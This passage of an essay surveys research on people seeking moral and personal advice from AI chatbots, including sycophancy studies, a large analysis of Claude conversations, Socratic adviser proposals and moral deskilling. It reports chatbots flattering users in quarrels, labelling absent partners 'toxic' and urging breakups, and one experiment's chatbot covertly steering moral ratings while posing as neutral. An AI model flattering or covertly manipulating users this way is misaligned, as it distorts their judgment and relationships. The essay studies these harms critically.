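Neither experiment included people who received no reply, so some of the difference may have come from the other chatbot making people more self-critical. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. If one group ended up a point surer of itself, the chatbot's leaning caused the difference, rather than the merits of the quarrels.

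The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If the daughter's AI never asks why her brother was angry, she may come away with more reasons for her own view and no idea what his was. Those reasons could be good, and she would not have deferred to the AI, but its selection of reasons would have influenced her much as a verdict would.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, even though these replies had made them less likely to mend a relationship.

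Over a longer period, the effect on how people use AI appears to be smaller. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. People seem to make slightly more of these requests when a chatbot leans strongly either way, but the requests became significantly more common over the three weeks only with the affirming chatbot.

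### Approval and regret

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, looks for three risks in ordinary use of AI: that a user will come to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that are not really her own, or act against her values. The researchers had AI models screen and rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. By their standard, deferring to AI does a user no harm if she ends up with true beliefs and a choice that fits her values.

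Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false belief, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software. In some of the worst cases, the AI called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and told the user to leave. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges and told them how long to wait before sending each one.

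These figures measure risk, and many of the conversations may have done no harm. The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their values in only 0.018% of conversations. Some users sent a message the AI had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But the researchers could see regret only if a person expressed it to Claude in the same conversation. Someone who left her partner on an AI's advice and regretted it a year later would not appear in the figures, so the true number is probably higher.

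They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users had visibly come to believe something false, apparently because they had not noticed. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, and these users had often expressed regret in the conversation. A user's approval therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to harm only when the user has recognised the harm.

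The ratings are limited too, since only some users give them and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. But companies use people's preferences to train their models, so it matters which replies people prefer. *Who's in Charge?* reports a test of one model that Anthropic trained to predict those preferences. The model did not much encourage or discourage the risky replies, which is better than the user ratings would suggest but does not reduce the problem.

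People's preferences also depend on what they are asked to consider. Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of replies, one from an ordinary model and one from a version retrained to give fewer verdicts. People who were asked which reply they preferred chose the retrained version 46% of the time. Others, who were asked to choose as if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves, chose it 53% of the time. The difference is small, but a company that asked only the first question would train its model to give more verdicts.

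The daughter could find better evidence than her own satisfaction. Levitt encouraged participants to name a friend or relative who could report separately on how they were doing, and about 30% did. Six months after the decision, she might ask a friend who has no stake in where she lives whether she seems better or worse for it. Her brother would be a poor choice because he wants her to come home.

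## Using AI advice without adopting its verdict

The daughter could ask the AI to help her think instead of asking it what to do, and then make the decision herself. Several philosophers have proposed advisers that would work this way, mostly for moral questions.

### Telling people and getting them to see

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) introduces the idea with an example. Sonja and Rahij are thinking of going for a walk when Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who will take his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she turns round and sees the rain herself. She ends up with the same belief either way. But if she later learns that Rahij likes to play tricks, she has a reason to doubt the belief only if he told her.

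Landes, Voinea and Uszkai contrast deference with inspiration, which is prompting a person to see for herself. They think a moral adviser should be an "inspiration machine" rather than an "authority machine", because only an inspiration machine would help its users become better at moral thinking.

An adviser can prompt a useful thought without believing what they say. Rahij often jokes to Sonja, a biologist, that she messed up the statistics in her new paper, though he has no idea whether she did. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij's ignorance doesn't matter, because she knows about the mistake from checking. Similarly, if an AI's reply includes the question "Has anyone asked your father what he wants?", the daughter can see for herself that nobody has and that it matters. Sparrow and Flenady's objection that a machine cannot stand behind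 its words does not apply, because she is not trusting the AI on either point.

Sonja still needs some reason to think the question is worth her time. She usually laughs at Rahij's joke, but she would check her work if a colleague trained in statistics asked whether she had run the right tests. The adviser's record therefore matters, but the standard is much lower than it is for deference. Being right one time in ten is not enough to justify deferring to an adviser, but someone whose questions uncover a problem that often may be well worth hearing.

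What people can learn in this way depends on their abilities. Anyone can see that the sky is blue, but few people know enough physics to check an explanation of why. A son who has never cared what his father wants may see no point in the question about his father's wishes. The daughter may see only what suits her. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, expect people to accept advice that fits what they already think and reject the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". The paper discusses advisers that make recommendations, but people can ignore an unwelcome question just as easily.

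You can't tell from the form of a message alone whether it gives a verdict or helps someone think. "Are you sure you want to put him in a home?" is a verdict phrased as a question. A blunt claim, such as that a daughter owes her father no more than she owes any other old man, could help her think if she treats it as something to test.

### Four ways to keep the decision

The daughter could use an AI in at least four ways that leave the judging to her:

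| Approach | What she provides | What she gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic adviser | A tentative answer and her reasons | Questions about her facts, concepts and logic |
| List of considerations | A description of the situation | Options, or reasons for and against each one, with no recommendation |
| Answering first | Her own answer, written down before she asks | The AI's answer, to compare with hers |
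| Several systems | The same question, put to each of them | Several answers, which may conflict |

**A Socratic adviser** questions people as Socrates did in Plato's dialogues. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed one in 2020, and Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) developed the idea. Suppose the daughter writes that she must care for her father at home because he wants to be there. The adviser might ask whether her brother must do the same. If she replies that he has children to look after, it could point out that, by her own reasoning, her father's wishes are not the only thing that matters, and ask why her work should count for less than her brother's children. She might have a good answer, but the adviser would leave her to work it out herself.

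Lara wants the adviser to stay neutral between moral theories. It would check whether the daughter's facts are right, her concepts clear and her reasoning valid, and whether she has imagined how the others involved think and feel. Lara argues that a clever user could not defend just any view this way, because these requirements would rule out many widely held moral positions. He accepts that several incompatible positions would still pass, which could leave the daughter with equally consistent cases for staying abroad and for going home.

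People may also dislike being questioned. Lara notes that Euthyphro breaks off his conversation with Socrates because he is in a hurry. Lara concedes that his proposed adviser would suit only people who to some extent share Socrates's view that an unexamined life is not worth living. He had to speculate about how to build it, but today anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to question them and withhold its opinion. However, they have to show the chatbot their tentative answer, and a sycophantic chatbot may question that answer too gently.

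Users can ask an AI for **a list of considerations**, since models in Zhu and Lazar's tests were good at noticing what matters in a dilemma. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes a woman called Flora who cannot decide whether to order meat in a restaurant. An assistant could give her arguments for eating meat, for vegetarianism and for veganism, based on values she already holds.

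But any list of arguments depends on a choice of which to include and in what order. Suppose there are three good reasons for the daughter to stay abroad and three for her to go home. If the AI lists all three reasons for staying but only one for going, it will push her towards staying, even if every line is true and it recommends nothing. She will find the omission hard to notice, because a list is most useful to someone who could not have written it herself. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that users could ever adequately confirm that an assistant was serving their values rather than its developers'.

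An adviser can also steer people by asking questions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an ethics coach "with neutral position" while subtly influencing the rating. It was to lower ratings above 5, using questions and comparisons to draw attention to mitigating factors such as the wrongdoer's motives, and to raise ratings below 5. According to the paper, the changes lasted. Someone checking these conversations for signs of deference might have mistaken the chatbot for a good Socratic adviser.

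The daughter can reduce this risk by asking the AI for the best case for each option in separate conversations, and by asking a person who disagrees with her what is missing. She would still rely somewhat on the AI's choice of reasons, but not on its verdict.

**Answering first** gives her a record of what she thought before the AI influenced her, which is useful because people judge that influence badly, as most of Krügel's participants did. If she writes down that she is 70% sure she should stay, and why, she can later see whether she changed her mind because of a new reason or only because the AI disagreed. She should not show the AI her note at first, since a sycophantic AI might just agree with it.

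Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also make a person stubborn, because she has committed herself to it. In the experiments with AdviceAI, all participants answered before seeing its advice, and the advice still influenced them. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether answering first reduced that influence.

The daughter could also treat the AI's verdict like a coin toss and notice how she feels about the result. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about how a coin landed reflected what they had already wanted. If the AI recommends staying and she is disappointed, she has learned something about her priorities, even if the recommendation is poor. This works better for personal questions than for moral ones, because her disappointment at being told that she owes her father care is not evidence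 that she doesn't.

**Asking several systems** is most useful when they disagree, because their training is similar and their agreement is therefore weak evidence. If two chatbots give similar estimates of her father's risk of falling but differ about whether she should go home, they probably disagree about how much the risk matters, which is the question she has to decide.

However, she may keep asking until she hears what she wants. If each of three systems independently had a 40% chance of recommending that she stay, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Liu and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he asks a priest whose leanings he knows, he has already partly chosen his answer. The daughter can guard against this by deciding in advance which systems to ask and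 reading all the replies. But each company will then have a record of her family's troubles. O'Neill and colleagues warn that information about people's moral views is especially sensitive, and imagine landlords, employers and divorce lawyers wanting to see it.

### Testing whether people reason better

There is little evidence that any of these approaches improves moral judgment. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) comes closest to providing it. Groups discussed moral questions with a supportive AI teammate, with a contrarian one or with no AI. The researchers scored how well people backed up their claims with reasons and qualifications. Groups with the supportive AI averaged 0.86 and groups without AI averaged 0.76, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). Groups with the contrarian AI averaged 0.77.

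This is mildly encouraging for AI advisers that help people develop their own arguments, and less so for the idea, which O'Neill and colleagues mention, of having an AI play devil's advocate. But people can give plenty of reasons for a bad conclusion. The scores also come from the discussions, so they don't show whether anyone reasoned better afterwards, without the AI.

A second piece of evidence is about practice rather than AI advice. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports three pilot studies of structured exercises for people who oversee AI systems, and lists better moral reasoning among the benefits. The pilots mainly tested whether the exercises were practical, so they only weakly suggest that adults can improve their moral judgment by working through cases.

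Landes, Voinea and Uszkai suggest a stricter standard when they ask what would happen if the adviser stopped working. Someone who had only followed its advice would be no better at moral thinking than before. Researchers could apply this standard by giving some people an adviser that makes recommendations, some an adviser that asks questions, and some no adviser. After several months, they would take the advisers away and see how everyone handled new cases. They would still need a way to judge the answers, so McGrath's problem would return, but they could at least check whether people noticed the relevant facts and whether irrelevant wording changed their verdicts.

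### Whether moral skill fades without practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that people who rely on machines for years may lose moral skill, which she calls moral deskilling. She thinks people develop this skill as they do others, through practice, by repeatedly noticing what matters in a situation and responding well. They get less practice if machines do this for them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai quote her warning that people would be diminished if they were "utterly helpless to act justly and compassionately" without machines' assistance.

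Losing a skill is not always bad. Regular use of satellite navigation seems to weaken people's spatial memory, but many drivers would accept that in return for getting lost less often. Vallor thinks moral skill is different because it is valuable in itself, as part of a good character. Moral skill also helps people judge an AI's advice. Someone who has lost it may never discover that the advice was bad, whereas a driver whose satnav sends her to the wrong town will find out when she arrives.

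The best-known evidence that AI weakens skills comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had begun using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards.

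Other researchers have disputed the explanation. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study included only 19 doctors. It did not report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. If the doctors had become less skilled, one would expect the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy to fall, but it didn't fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had also found no benefit from the same class of AI. So even in medicine, where researchers can count what a doctor finds, it is unclear whether AI has made anyone less skilled.

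The evidence about moral skill is even thinner. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that writing on the subject consists mostly of conceptual work and narrative reviews, with few attempts at measurement.

Findings about colonoscopies would not carry over straightforwardly to moral choices anyway, because a doctor may use AI in most of her procedures, while hardly anyone asks a chatbot about most of the moral choices they make. The daughter decides many times a day whether to be patient on the phone, tell a colleague an awkward truth or keep a small promise. These decisions give her practice even if she takes every large dilemma to an AI. She also has to notice that a situation raises a moral question before she can ask a chatbot about it, though she would not have to if an AI answered her messages for her.

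Moral skill may be more vulnerable in other ways. A hospital can check whether its doctors are missing adenomas, but nobody counts how often a person overlooks someone else's interests. People also face some moral questions, such as what to do about a failing parent, only once or twice in their lives, so if the daughter lets the AI decide, she may not get another chance to learn from making that kind of decision.

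AI can also improve skills. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite research in which professional Go players got better after studying how AI played the game. But the players could see which moves won, and moral advice has no equivalent of winning. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which draws on Vallor, suggests that people who delegate technical tasks could use the time they save to develop better judgment. It also warns that they may always delegate the same task first, and offers no sure way to prevent this. If the daughter has AI write every difficult message to her brother, her judgment may improve in other areas, but she may never learn to tell him something he doesn't want to hear.

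A good teacher tries to become unnecessary, and Liu and colleagues doubt that an AI adviser would know when to do this. Its maker would also have little reason to encourage it, since a customer who no longer needed the adviser might stop paying.

### When millions ask the same few systems

Even if each person's use of AI is harmless, the combined effect may be bad. Suppose 100 families face the same moral question, and each consults a different adviser who has an 80% chance of being right. If the advisers' errors are independent, about 20 families will get a wrong answer, and there is almost no chance that most will. The families who got the right answer may then help the others see their mistake. If all 100 families instead consult one AI that is also right 80% of the time and gives them all the same answer, the expected number of wrong answers is still 20. But there is a 20% chance that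 all 100 families are wrong, with none of them able to point out the mistake.

Cheng and colleagues fear that heavy reliance on a few systems would make people's judgments more alike and give the companies behind those systems disproportionate influence over people's values. They did not measure either effect. Liu and colleagues add that only governments and large companies could afford to build a general moral adviser, and that some might use it for social control.

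Some evidence suggests that people's views could converge. Studies by Kasat and Patel and their colleagues suggest that different companies' models make similar judgments, and one by Lyu and colleagues suggests that a chatbot's moral influence can last. If a billion people regularly talked to systems with similar moral leanings, those leanings would probably influence some of their views.

Other evidence points the opposite way. If the daughter and her brother each describe their quarrel to the same sycophantic chatbot, it may tell both that they behaved reasonably and so drive them further apart. Liu and colleagues worry that an adviser that learned from which advice its users accepted could increase moral polarisation in this way. Moral advice from AI also often changes people's views only slightly, and they still hear from relatives, priests and friends.

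Both effects could occur together. People might come to share an AI's general assumptions, for example that adult children may put their careers first, while growing more certain that they are in the right in their own quarrels. None of these studies tracked whether a population's moral views became more alike as more people used AI. Doing so would require surveying users and non-users repeatedly over several years, and the results would be hard to interpret because the two groups differ in other ways.

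### The rules companies give their models

The companies' influence depends partly on how they want their models to handle moral questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about this.

*Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the text the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company admits that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

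Anthropic does not present its constitution as a finished moral theory. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, a post by the blogger rickmossart, quotes the constitution's references to "widespread human ethical disagreement" and to collective moral knowledge that "is still evolving". An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that the constitution prescribes professional reticence on contested political and social questions and includes "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" among its core values.

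OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it now rests on five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the new version includes a default on supporting it.

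OpenAI stated a similar aim for an earlier version of its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company's models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

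These aims are sensible but leave a lot undecided. When the daughter asks whether she owes her father care at home, a model could support her agency by listing considerations, asking her questions or giving a frank opinion that she is free to reject. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

A company is not neutral just because it declines to take sides. The article in Lawfare describes the constitution's values as those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and objects that the constitution treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. In many families, an old man, his children and his siblings decide together where he should live. An AI that keeps reminding his daughter that the choice is hers may be trying to respect her independence,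 but it has assumed that she should decide alone. She could tell it that her family makes such decisions together, and it would probably adapt, but she would first have to notice the assumption.
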